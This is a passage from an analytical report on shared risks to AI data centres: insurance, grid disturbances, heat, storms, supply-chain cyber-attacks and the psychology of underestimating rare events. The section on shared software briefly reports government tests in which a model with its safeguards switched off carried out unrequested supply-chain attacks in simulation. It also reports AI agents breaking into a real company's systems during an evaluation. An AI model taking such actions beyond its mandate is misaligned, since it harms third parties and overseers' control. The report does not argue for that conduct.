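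Insurance changed faster than construction. Standard property, cyber and business-interruption policies usually exclude war damage, and many Gulf businesses had dropped separate war cover because they trusted the region's reputation for calm. Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover* quotes an analyst who put the price of war cover for Gulf real estate at 6% to 8% of the property's value, up from well under 1% in peacetime. If those are yearly rates, insuring the roughly $30 billion first phase of the UAE campus would cost about $2 billion a year. Probably nobody could buy that much cover, because the largest insurance packages for data centres anywhere cover up to about $8.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*.

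### When data centres leave the grid together

Sudden losses of data-centre load had already led the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to issue its alerts of 2025 and 2026. The best-documented case began on July 10, 2024, when a surge arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage spikes, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. According to NERC's incident review of January 2025, automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, and each attempt caused another fault. The voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

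Batteries carry a data centre's servers through such dips, but the equipment that controls the batteries often counts them too. Under a common setting, a third dip within a minute switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. Any one of the six dips would probably have had little effect, but together they caused the grid to lose about 1,500 megawatts of load, all of it from data centres. Reuters later reported that about 60 sites were involved.

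The frequency of the eastern grid rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz because the grid is so large. Voltage was the greater problem, climbing to as much as 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect capacitor banks, which raise voltage, to bring it down. They also had to manage the return of the load, since reconnecting 1,500 megawatts at once would have caused a sudden shortage of generation instead of a surplus.

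The data centres' users would have noticed nothing, because each site protected its own servers. Many sites with similar settings caused the disturbance by responding to the same dips. This was a common-cause failure in which no equipment at the data centres broke.

A smaller grid can absorb less sudden loss of load. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, has estimated that it could lose about 2,600 megawatts of load at once before the frequency rose too far. Three one-gigawatt campuses disconnecting at once would exceed that. If the frequency or voltage moves far enough, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, so a surplus of power can lead to a blackout. The data centres that disconnected first would then have to run on diesel until the grid was restored.

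Better settings would reduce the danger and cost little compared with new transmission lines. They could keep a site connected through more voltage dips, or reconnect it automatically in stages. Data-centre operators have some reason to resist, because the change would slightly raise the risk to their own servers and mostly benefit other users of the grid.

### Ice, heat and hail

Winter Storm Fern brought snow and ice to much of the central and eastern United States in late January 2026. It cut power to more than a million homes and businesses, with some of the worst damage in Tennessee and Mississippi. Karen Clark & Company, which models catastrophes for insurers, estimated insured losses at about $6.7 billion. That total covers all kinds of property, so it is a poor measure of the storm's effect on data centres. Much of the damage was to local power lines, whereas the largest data centres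 take their power from the high-voltage network.

Fern also led the US Department of Energy to issue emergency orders that allowed grid operators to call on backup generators at data centres and other large sites. This is a sensible use of otherwise idle equipment, but it burns fuel that a site would need if its own supply failed. A data centre that starts with 48 hours of diesel and runs its generators for a day to help the grid has 24 hours left, when ice may be blocking the roads to fuel lorries.

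Extreme heat can disable neighbouring data centres together. Cooling equipment works properly only up to a certain outdoor temperature, and nearby sites with similar limits will reach them at about the same time. On July 19, 2022, when the temperature in London reached 40°C, cooling systems failed at both Google and Oracle data centres there. A customer using one company's London site as a backup for the other's could have lost both that afternoon. Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, did lose both of its own data centres that day and needed weeks to restore all its systems.

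Tornadoes and hail affect smaller areas, but the AI data centres in their path are becoming larger and more expensive. About 40% of American data-centre capacity is in zones often exposed to tornadoes, according to figures from the reinsurer Swiss Re in Hindustan Times, and more than a quarter faces large hail several times a year. Many operators put lithium batteries close to the chips to steady the power supply, so a battery fire could destroy the most valuable equipment in the building.

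Concentrating data centres in one place can make the risk much harder to insure, even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose 25 scattered sites are worth $1 billion each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being destroyed in a year. The expected loss is $25 million a year. A single $25 billion site with the same chance of destruction has the same expected loss, but its insurer must be able to pay $25 billion at once. With cover limited to about $8.5 billion, the owner would bear roughly two-thirds of the loss.

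Howden found that natural-catastrophe, war and liability exposures cluster in ways that individual insurance programmes don't capture, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*. An insurer that covers a data centre, its power supplier and its largest tenant may treat them as three separate risks, even though one tornado could trigger claims on all three policies.

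### Attacks through shared software and suppliers

A cyber-attack can disable sites on different continents if they share software or a supplier. The clearest example is NotPetya, malicious code that attackers released on June 27, 2017, through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. Once inside a company's network, it spread between Windows machines on its own and made their data unreadable. It reached international companies through their Ukrainian offices. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and a White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion.

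After the NotPetya attack, the Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Restoring its domain controllers, the servers that determine who may log on to the network, was particularly difficult. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that Maersk had about 150 of them around the world, each with a copy of the same data, so that any one could replace the others. NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had happened to disconnect. A copy deliberately kept offline would have protected Maersk better than the many online copies did.

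Cloud providers take more precautions than Maersk did in 2017, but far more companies depend on them. In 2018 Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that a cyber incident that took one of the three largest cloud providers offline in the United States for three to six days would cause total losses of $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion. Insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion of that. In 2017 Lloyd's had estimated that an extreme disruption of cloud services would cause an average loss of $53 billion, with a range of $15 billion to $121 billion.

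The scenarios are old and probably understate today's exposure. AWS's revenue was about $26 billion in 2018, and Haranas puts it at an annual rate of $169 billion in mid-2026. But no outage of a large provider without physical damage has lasted as long as the scenarios assume. After Amazon's software fault of October 2025, the analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses of between $38 million and $581 million. Some policies begin to pay only after 12 or 24 hours, so most of that outage would have fallen within their waiting period.

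Insurance for state-backed attacks is also uncertain. Merck, an American drug company, claimed $1.4 billion for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, but its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck in 2022 and 2023. Lloyd's has since required its cyber insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks explicitly, so a company in Merck's position today might get nothing.

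AI systems are making such attacks easier. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, it was reporting progress faster than that trend. In September, the institute reported on tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The model completed an unrequested attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

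These were simulations, and the release version has safeguards, so the percentages are not estimates of real attacks. But in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more, and the answer may differ between a large cloud provider that can install a repair within hours and a small supplier that takes months.

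### Why past frequency is a poor guide

Estimates for solar storms assume that the sun behaves much as it did a century ago, but estimates for attacks have no such assumption to rely on. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022, so by March 2026 they had operated for a combined total of about ten years without a military strike. Even on the most favourable assumptions, that record was weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of a strike had been 26% a year in each region, ten quiet years would still have occurred about 5% of the time.

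Amazon's data centres had no history of attack, but other valuable industrial sites in the Gulf, also within range of hostile drones, had been hit in recent years. In 2019 drones and missiles struck the Abqaiq oil-processing plant in Saudi Arabia and briefly halved the country's oil output, and in January 2022 Yemen's Houthi forces attacked a fuel depot in Abu Dhabi. These attacks would have given a planner a better comparison than the record of data centres worldwide, most of which are far from any war.

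The record also misleads when attacks are becoming more frequent. Suppose that the rate of attacks has been doubling every d years and is now r a year. The average rate over the past n years is then

r × d/(n ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−n/d))

If the rate of successful attacks doubles every two years, the average over the past ten years is only 28% of the current rate. A planner who has seen one successful attack in ten years and assumes a constant rate might expect 0.5 attacks in the next five years, or a 39% chance of at least one. If the rate keeps doubling every two years, the expected number is 4.8 and the chance is over 99%. With a doubling time of ten years, the chance is about 56%.

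Nobody has measured a doubling time for attacks that disable data centres. AI models have quickly become more capable, but attacks also need people who want to carry them out and targets that remain vulnerable. Nine years later, NotPetya is still usually described as the costliest cyber-attack, which is evidence against any simple forecast of steady growth. Rates can also fall. EnterpriseAM reports that the fighting between Iran, Israel and the United States has not returned to the intensity it had in March and April, so a forecast based on those two months alone would have been too high.

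For these reasons, an estimate of how likely attacks are should start from what an attacker could do and would gain, and use the historical count as a check. Some of the evidence is public, such as the list of 18 companies the Revolutionary Guard published in late March and said it might target. The list included American technology firms and G42, the Emirati company leading the 5-gigawatt campus. The jump in war-risk premiums is also evidence, although premiums reflect a shortage of willing insurers as well as the chance of damage.

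### When an adversary chooses the targets

A solar storm is most dangerous where the ground conducts electricity poorly, regardless of which companies have built there. An attacker, however, looks for the sites whose loss would do the most harm or attract the most attention, so building a larger data centre can raise both the chance of an attack and the loss if one succeeds. Protecting one site may also shift the danger to another. If jamming equipment halves the risk at a site in Abu Dhabi, the overall risk may fall by much less than half, because the attacker can turn to an unprotected site in Dubai.

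Because attackers choose their targets, failures at separate sites are also more likely to coincide. Suppose that two zones each have a 1% chance of a long outage in a year. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 1 in 10,000. But suppose that attacks cause only a tenth of each zone's outages, and that an attack that disables one zone has a 50% chance of disabling the other. Attacks alone then create a 5 in 10,000 chance of losing both, which brings the total to about six times the figure for independent failures.

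The cause of the first failure should therefore determine where customers move their systems. After an ordinary equipment fault, a customer can reasonably move to the next zone, because the fault has little effect on the risk to other buildings. On March 1, AWS advised customers in the UAE to restore their systems either in one of the region's unaffected zones or in another region. Anyone who chose the second zone to fail had to move again within a day. Once an operator knows that an attack caused the damage, it is safer to move out of the attacker's reach, even if the nearest zone is working and the move costs more. AWS soon recommended regions outside the Middle East, ideally in Europe.

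An attacker may also wait until the backups are already weak. During a heatwave, an operator's spare cooling could already be in use, and during a winter storm its generators could be low on fuel. Multiplying the separate chances of a cyber-attack and extreme weather would understate the risk of both happening together, because attackers can use the weather forecast to choose when to strike. Distance protects a copy in Europe from drones, but malicious software could still reach it, so the copy also needs separate passwords and administrators, and should preferably be offline some of the time.

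## Why individual designers underestimate rare shocks

Amazon opened its UAE region in 2022, after the drone attacks on other industrial sites in the Gulf. Its planners may have known of those attacks and accepted the risk, so the loss of the region doesn't prove they misjudged it. But capable people often misjudge risks they could have looked up, and psychologists have studied how they make these errors since the 1960s.

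Four findings help explain why a designer might leave a rare shock out of a plan. People estimate ranges that are too narrow, overlook causes missing from the list in front of them, plan from the details of their own project instead of the record of similar ones, and rely on experience too short to include the event. Other experiments have found that people can also worry too much about rare dangers, mostly when someone has described the danger to them.

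### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers call overconfidence. Overestimation means thinking that one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. An engineer who expects a site to be down for one hour a year, when the true average is ten, overestimates its reliability. Overplacement means wrongly thinking that one is better than others, for example by ranking one's own average site among the best in the industry. Overprecision means being too certain that an estimate is right. Even an engineer who doesn't overestimate the site's reliability can be overprecise, for example by feeling 99% sure that it will be down for between nine and eleven hours next year.

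These errors do not always occur together. Moore and Healy had 82 people take 18 ten-question quizzes and estimate their own and another participant's scores. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores by 0.79 points on average but wrongly thought that others had done better. On the easy ones, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 points but thought they had beaten others by more than they had. Overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. People were 90.5% confident in ranges that contained the true score only 73.1% of the time.

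Of the three, overprecision distorts estimates of rare events the most. Suppose the temperature on the hottest day of each year at a data centre follows a bell curve with an average of 35°C, and the cooling fails above 40°C. The correct 90% range is 31 to 39°C. A designer gets the average right but gives a 90% range of 32.8 to 37.2°C.

On a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations (a measure of spread) either side of the average. The correct range implies a standard deviation of 2.43°C, so 40°C is 2.06 standard deviations above the average, and the cooling fails in about 1 year in 50. The designer's range implies a standard deviation of 1.34°C, which would put 40°C 3.74 standard deviations above the average and make the cooling fail in about 1 year in 10,000. The designer's error is much smaller near the middle of the curve, so nothing would reveal it in most years. For example,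 the true chance that the hottest day exceeds 36°C is 34%, and the designer's figure is 23%.

The designer's range would contain the actual figure in 63% of years instead of 90%. The table shows the same calculation for other degrees of overprecision.

| Share of "90%" ranges that contain the true value | How rare a 1-in-50 event appears |
|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 1 in 50 |
| 81% | 1 in 200 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,800 |
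| 64% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 3.7 million |

The effect looks especially large with a bell curve because the tail is thin. Suppose the tail were fat instead, with the chance of a hot day falling with the cube of its distance from the average. The same designer would then estimate the chance of a 1-in-50 event as about 1 in 300, which is still a sixfold error. A designer who also assumes a bell curve when the tail is fat makes a second mistake.

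### Ranges that are too narrow

In a classic 1969 experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa at Harvard asked students factual questions with numerical answers and had them give ranges that they were 98% sure contained the truth. About 20 of 1,000 correct answers should have fallen outside these ranges, but 426 did. Another group gave ranges with 99.9% confidence, and about 40% of the correct answers still fell outside, so asking for more certainty barely made people more cautious. Feedback reduced the share outside the 98% ranges from 34% to 19% in groups that saw their results and tried again.

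*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that in experiments with many kinds of people, 20% to 50% of true values fell outside the ranges that people were 98% sure contained them. One explanation, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, is that people start from a best guess and adjust too little in each direction.

Experts make the same mistake when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven missed. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the errors independent, all seven would miss in only about one of 128 such tests. But the engineers all judged the same embankment and may have shared one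 misunderstanding about the clay, so the result is weaker evidence than seven separate failures would be. The possibility of shared misunderstandings is also a reason not to treat agreement among experts as independent confirmation.

The evidence closest to AI systems comes from software professionals who estimated how much work a task would take. Magne Jørgensen and Karl Halvor Teigen gave 12 of them 30 completed maintenance tasks and a small database of similar projects. For each task, the professionals gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the actual effort, and then learned what it was. Their ranges contained the actual effort 64% of the time for the first ten tasks, 70% for the next ten and 81% for the last ten. *Better Sure than Safe?*, by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, found that ranges in real software projects were also much too narrow.

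If the same professionals were equally overprecise about the hottest day of the year, they would judge a 1-in-50 event to be 1 in 9,000 at the start and 1 in 200 at the end. Nobody has shown that this overprecision carries over from workloads to disasters. The improvement is less likely to carry over than the overprecision, because it came from checking 20 estimates against the truth, and a designer who estimates a 50-year event may never get to check one. In other experiments, most developers stayed overconfident even with repeated and prompt feedback. Those who improved had used an explicit method for judging their uncertainty instead of intuition alone.

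Some developers also give narrow ranges on purpose because they expect managers to see a wide range as a sign of incompetence, according to Overcoming Bias' *Bosses Prefer Overconfident Managers*.

### Trick questions and the wording of a question

Critics argue that much of the evidence for overconfidence comes from how researchers choose their questions. Quiz writers like questions whose obvious answer is wrong, and people who rely on sensible rules of thumb do badly on them. Gerd Gigerenzer and two colleagues tested this in 1991. They drew a random sample of large German cities, paired them, and asked people which city in each pair had more inhabitants and how sure they were. People were right 71.7% of the time and reported 70.8% confidence on average. On ordinary general-knowledge questions, the same people were right 52.9% of the time but reported 66.7% confidence. The overconfidence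 disappeared when the questions were representative. Peter Juslin reached a similar conclusion in Sweden.

This objection seriously weakens experiments in which people choose between two answers. In one experiment, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. Slovic and colleagues report that when people gave odds of 10,000 to 1, they were right only 87% of the time. But the researchers had chosen the pairs, and some were misleading. For example, 30% of participants gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide was more common.

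In 1999 Juslin and two colleagues found that people who showed almost no overconfidence with two-choice questions gave ranges that were far too narrow on the same subject. Moore and Healy note that some ways of asking reduce this overprecision a great deal, such as proposing a range and asking how likely it is to contain the truth, but that none of them makes people's ranges too wide.

For software projects, Jørgensen recommends in *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* that someone other than the estimator choose the values that matter for the plan, and that the estimator then say how likely the work is to exceed them. For a data centre, the planner would ask how often the outdoor temperature will pass 40°C instead of asking for a 90% range.

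Gigerenzer's point also applies to disasters. Suppose a designer judges 200 hazards and is well calibrated, so that events rated at 1% happen 1% of the time. The hazards that later cause outages will still include many that the designer rated as unlikely, and an investigator who looks only at the hazards that caused outages will conclude that the designer was overconfident. The outages in Bahrain and the UAE are therefore poor evidence about cloud designers' judgement in general. A fair test would also count the hazards that designers rated as unlikely and that never caused an outage.

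### Causes that nobody listed

Engineers often analyse how a system can fail by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when part of a tree is missing. The full tree, for a car that fails to start, had six named branches, including the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

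Some participants saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief such as theft. Those who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to these branches and 7.8% to "all other problems", so people who saw the shorter tree should have put 46.8% under "other". They put only 14% there and gave most of the missing branches' share to the causes they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

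| Group | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the short tree | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first short tree | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, second short tree | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics, first short tree | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about 41% of the missing branches' share to "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That description understates the difference, although its exact size is uncertain because only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were also more accurate, although they still did not fully correct for the missing causes.

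This may happen partly because people who are unsure how to divide 100 failures start by giving each category an equal share and then adjust. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, by Ding and Feldman, calls this starting point an "ignorance prior". An equal share is about 14% with seven categories and 25% with four, an increase of 75%. The students' estimate for "other" on the first short tree rose by a similar amount, 79%, but the other two groups' estimates roughly tripled or more. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch a larger total share when it was split into two. A designer who lists six kinds of hardware fault and a single line for "external events" may therefore underrate external events because of the list's layout.

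Participants may reasonably have trusted the researchers to list the main causes. The instructions said that the list probably left some out, but not that it left out nearly half. Designers who write their own lists have less reason for such trust, since nobody has vouched that those lists are complete, though designers who copy a standard template have some reason for it, because they may assume that its writers checked it.

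Underestimating unlisted causes has a modest direct effect on an estimate of total risk. Suppose the listed causes give a site a 1% chance of a long outage each year. A designer who thinks like the mechanics would attribute 21.5% of outages to unlisted causes and estimate a total of about 1.3%. If unlisted causes really accounted for 44.1% of outages, the total would be about 1.8%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a failure to start less likely overall.

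Leaving a rare shock out of a fault tree can do more harm to the design than to the probability estimate, because engineers don't build defences against a branch labelled "other". Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire in 1975 damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The systems were otherwise separate, but their electrical cables ran together. A fault tree with one branch for each cooling system would have looked reassuring unless it also had a branch for a cable fire.

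### Planning from the details of one project

Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in the late 1970s for predictions that are too optimistic even though the predictor knows that similar projects took longer. They distinguished the inside view, in which a planner thinks through the steps of the project and adds up the time, from the outside view, in which the planner starts from what happened to similar projects.

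Kahneman's own example was a textbook he was helping to write in Israel. The team members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months, but the book took another eight years. After they made their estimates, Kahneman asked a colleague how comparable teams had fared. The colleague said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had made his own optimistic estimate minutes earlier without thinking of those teams.

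In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross studied 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses. On average, the students expected to need 33.9 days, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took an average of 55.5 days. Fewer than a third finished within their predicted time, and fewer than half within their worst-case time.

In another experiment, students thought aloud while making their predictions. Only about 7% of their thoughts were about their own past experiences, and even fewer were about possible problems. Reminding students of past projects did little by itself, but the bias disappeared when they also had to explain how that experience applied to the present task. Students who predicted how long someone else would take were not overly optimistic and, if anything, expected delays that did not happen.

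The worst-case estimates are the most relevant result for rare shocks. A designer can imagine every step going wrong and still miss a cause of delay that isn't one of the steps. Records of similar projects include the effects of such causes, even those the designer wouldn't think of. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reviewed 1,471 information-technology projects in 2011 and found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six exceeded its budget by about 200%. A planner who adds a 27% margin would have enough money for the average overrun but far too little for one project in six.

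Dam engineers have the same problem with physical failures. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled, yet engineers do not usually calculate a probability of failure. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed the engineers' certainty that they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction. Each solved problem made the dam look safer to them, but the engineers of most dams that failed had presumably solved the problems they found too. The 1 in 300 rate was therefore a better starting estimate, and an unusual number of problems was, if anything, a reason to raise that estimate.

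The planning fallacy only partly explains the neglect of solar storms or drones. The experiments measured how long tasks took, not whether a disaster struck. According to Moore and Healy, people also err in the opposite direction, often overestimating how long short tasks will take. And the outside view needs a suitable comparison group, which is hard to find for the rarest events. A planner could have defended comparing Amazon's buildings in the Gulf with either the world's data centres or the region's industrial sites.

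### Learning from years in which nothing happened

An engineer who has worked for 15 years has an 86% chance (0.99^15) of never having seen an event that strikes once in 100 years. If engineers judged by experience alone, the 14% who had seen it would estimate that it happens at least once every 15 years, over six times the true rate. The average estimate across many engineers in different places would be about right, but most engineers would underestimate the danger and could easily outvote the few who had seen it.

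Pooling experience helps only if the experience differs. If ten engineers each spent 15 years in a different region, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them has experienced the event. If all ten worked in one region and the event always strikes the whole region, the chance is only 14%, the same as for one engineer.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people choose when they can learn the odds only from experience. They gave 100 students in Haifa choices between two gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each press showed an outcome drawn at random with the same probabilities. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. The first option in each row of the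 table has the better average result.

| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance to win 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance to win 4 | 25% chance to win 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance to lose 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance to lose 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance to win 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
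| 2.5% chance to win 32 | 25% chance to win 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32 resembles a decision about whether to buy protection, with the certain loss as the insurance premium. Most people who had read the odds chose the certain loss, while most who had pressed the buttons took the gamble. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Only about 25 people faced each version, so the result in any single row is imprecise, and the difference in the second row could be due to chance.

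Small samples caused much of the difference. Students pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button. An outcome with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven presses. 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. They may have judged sensibly from what they saw, as an engineer might after 15 years without a shock.

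Researchers disagree about whether small samples are the whole explanation. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that people underweight rare events largely because they see too few of them. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people also give too little weight to the rare events they do see. In 2018, Dirk Wulff and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices that partly supports both sides. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience, but a gap remained when researchers almost eliminated sampling error.

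The dispute affects how much statistics can help. If engineers neglect a hazard only because they have not experienced it, telling them how often it occurs should solve the problem. If experience also reduces the weight they give to a known risk, the effect of the statistics may fade. One experiment suggests that it can. People who knew the odds chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average loss. At first they tended to take the certain loss, but within five rounds of feedback they came to prefer the gamble. An operator who pays for protection every year and sees no shock is in a similar position, although a few rounds in a laboratory are weak evidence about budget decisions made over years.

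The outcomes in these experiments were also much more common than the shocks that worry AI operators. The rarest outcome in the table had a 2.5% chance on every press. People who make a few dozen draws cannot learn anything useful about an event with a 0.01% chance, however they weigh what they see.

People who have lived through a disaster can still underestimate the next one. The geographer Robert Kates found in 1962 that people who managed property on flood plains tended to treat the largest recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. Slovic and colleagues quote his conclusion that they were "very much prisoners of their experience". A grid operator would make the same mistake by treating the storm of May 2024 as the worst that a grid has to survive.

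### When people exaggerate rare dangers

Neglect of rare events is far from universal. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) holds that people who read a description of a gamble usually choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. This helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The students in Haifa who read the odds chose in much the same way.

Direct estimates show a similar pattern. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which American students and members of the League of Women Voters learned how many people died in motor accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They put tornado deaths at 564 a year, when the true figure was about 99, and stroke deaths at about 7,100, when it was about 209,000. They were especially likely to overestimate dramatic causes. Their estimates also closely followed the number of deaths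 that two newspapers reported, though newspapers may reflect readers' fears as well as shape them. The *Wired* headline about a one-in-eight chance of a "catastrophic" solar storm probably affected its readers' estimates in the same way.

Some of the exaggeration may be reasonable. People who know little about how often an event happens should guess fairly close to the frequency they would expect of a typical event. Their guesses will then be too high for very rare events and too low for very common ones. Moore and Healy explain overestimation on hard quizzes in the same way. Shape of Code's *Impact of developer uncertainty on estimating probabilities* (2025), a blog post about software developers, notes that many experiments have replicated the pattern, but questions whether it is a bias at all. The mathematical model researchers use as the standard may not match the problems people face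 in practice.

These findings are compatible with neglect because the two occur in different situations. When a researcher names an event and asks how likely it is, people tend to guess high. When nobody names it, they may give it no weight, as with the missing branches of the fault tree. When they rely only on experience from their own work, most of them have never seen it. A designer might therefore ignore geomagnetic storms for ten years and then, after reading one alarming article, spend too much on protecting against them. Kahneman and Tversky thought people either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them, and that it is hard to predict which.

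Overprecision is harder to reconcile with the habit of overestimating the chance of rare events. An engineer might put the chance of a temperature above 40°C in any year too high, at 5%, and also give a 90% range for the hottest day that implies almost no chance of it. People may not check one answer against the other, so whether a rare shock enters the plan can depend on how the question is asked.

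### What is known about engineers and AI designers

None of these experiments tested people who design AI clusters or the data centres and grids that supply them. Students took part in most of the experiments. The professionals were mechanics, geotechnical engineers and software developers. The developers are the most similar to AI designers, but they estimated workloads, not external shocks.

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 people who contribute to a European country's official assessment of risks such as floods, war and nuclear accidents, and 118 master's students in related subjects. It measured confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. The analysts showed less of it than the students, even on questions unrelated to national risk. But they were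 no better than the students at recognising their own bias, and both groups tended to think they were less biased than the average person.

That result is encouraging about expertise, but the study examined confirmation bias and did not measure whether the analysts' ranges were too narrow. Confirmation bias can push an estimate of risk up or down, depending on what the analyst believed beforehand. The sample included over half of the country's national risk analysts, so it represents them well. The result is weaker evidence about engineers, who mostly think about rare disasters as a small part of another job.

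Applying such findings to computer engineering is an old idea. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, a review by Strigini, a specialist in computer dependability, draws on psychology textbooks to examine how far safety assessors should rely on experts' judgement, and suggests that people may overrate it. But the review contains no new experiments, so it too supports only a cautious inference from studies of other groups.

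Engineers may well do better than students on the faults they see often. When professional weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. They make many similar forecasts and learn each result within a day. An engineer who runs a cluster as large as the one that trained Llama 3 sees an interruption about every three hours. That engineer could test a forecast of next week's failures against more than 50 events, but a career is too short to test a forecast of a grid failure expected once in 100 years.

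## Why organisations leave known risks out of their plans

A good estimate of a rare risk helps only if someone with a budget acts on it. People inside the responsible organisations had documented the danger before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 and before a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Neither case involves AI, but investigators had access to internal records and witnesses, which outsiders seldom get after a data-centre failure.

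### The Challenger accident

Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's two solid-fuel rockets, destroying the shuttle 73 seconds after launch and killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and NASA's engineers and managers knew that gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights.

The physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman reported this in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident.

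For the main engines alone, managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The engineers therefore disagreed with each other as well as with the managers. Feynman made his own rough estimate from the record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

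NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for a mature design. The shuttle had two such rockets, so at that rate the chance of a rocket failure was about 1 in 25 per flight. NASA officials rejected the comparison, arguing that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

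The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which reassured managers but did little to settle the dispute. A vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of loss on each flight would complete 24 flights without a loss 79% of the time, and one with a 1 in 25 chance would do so 38% of the time.

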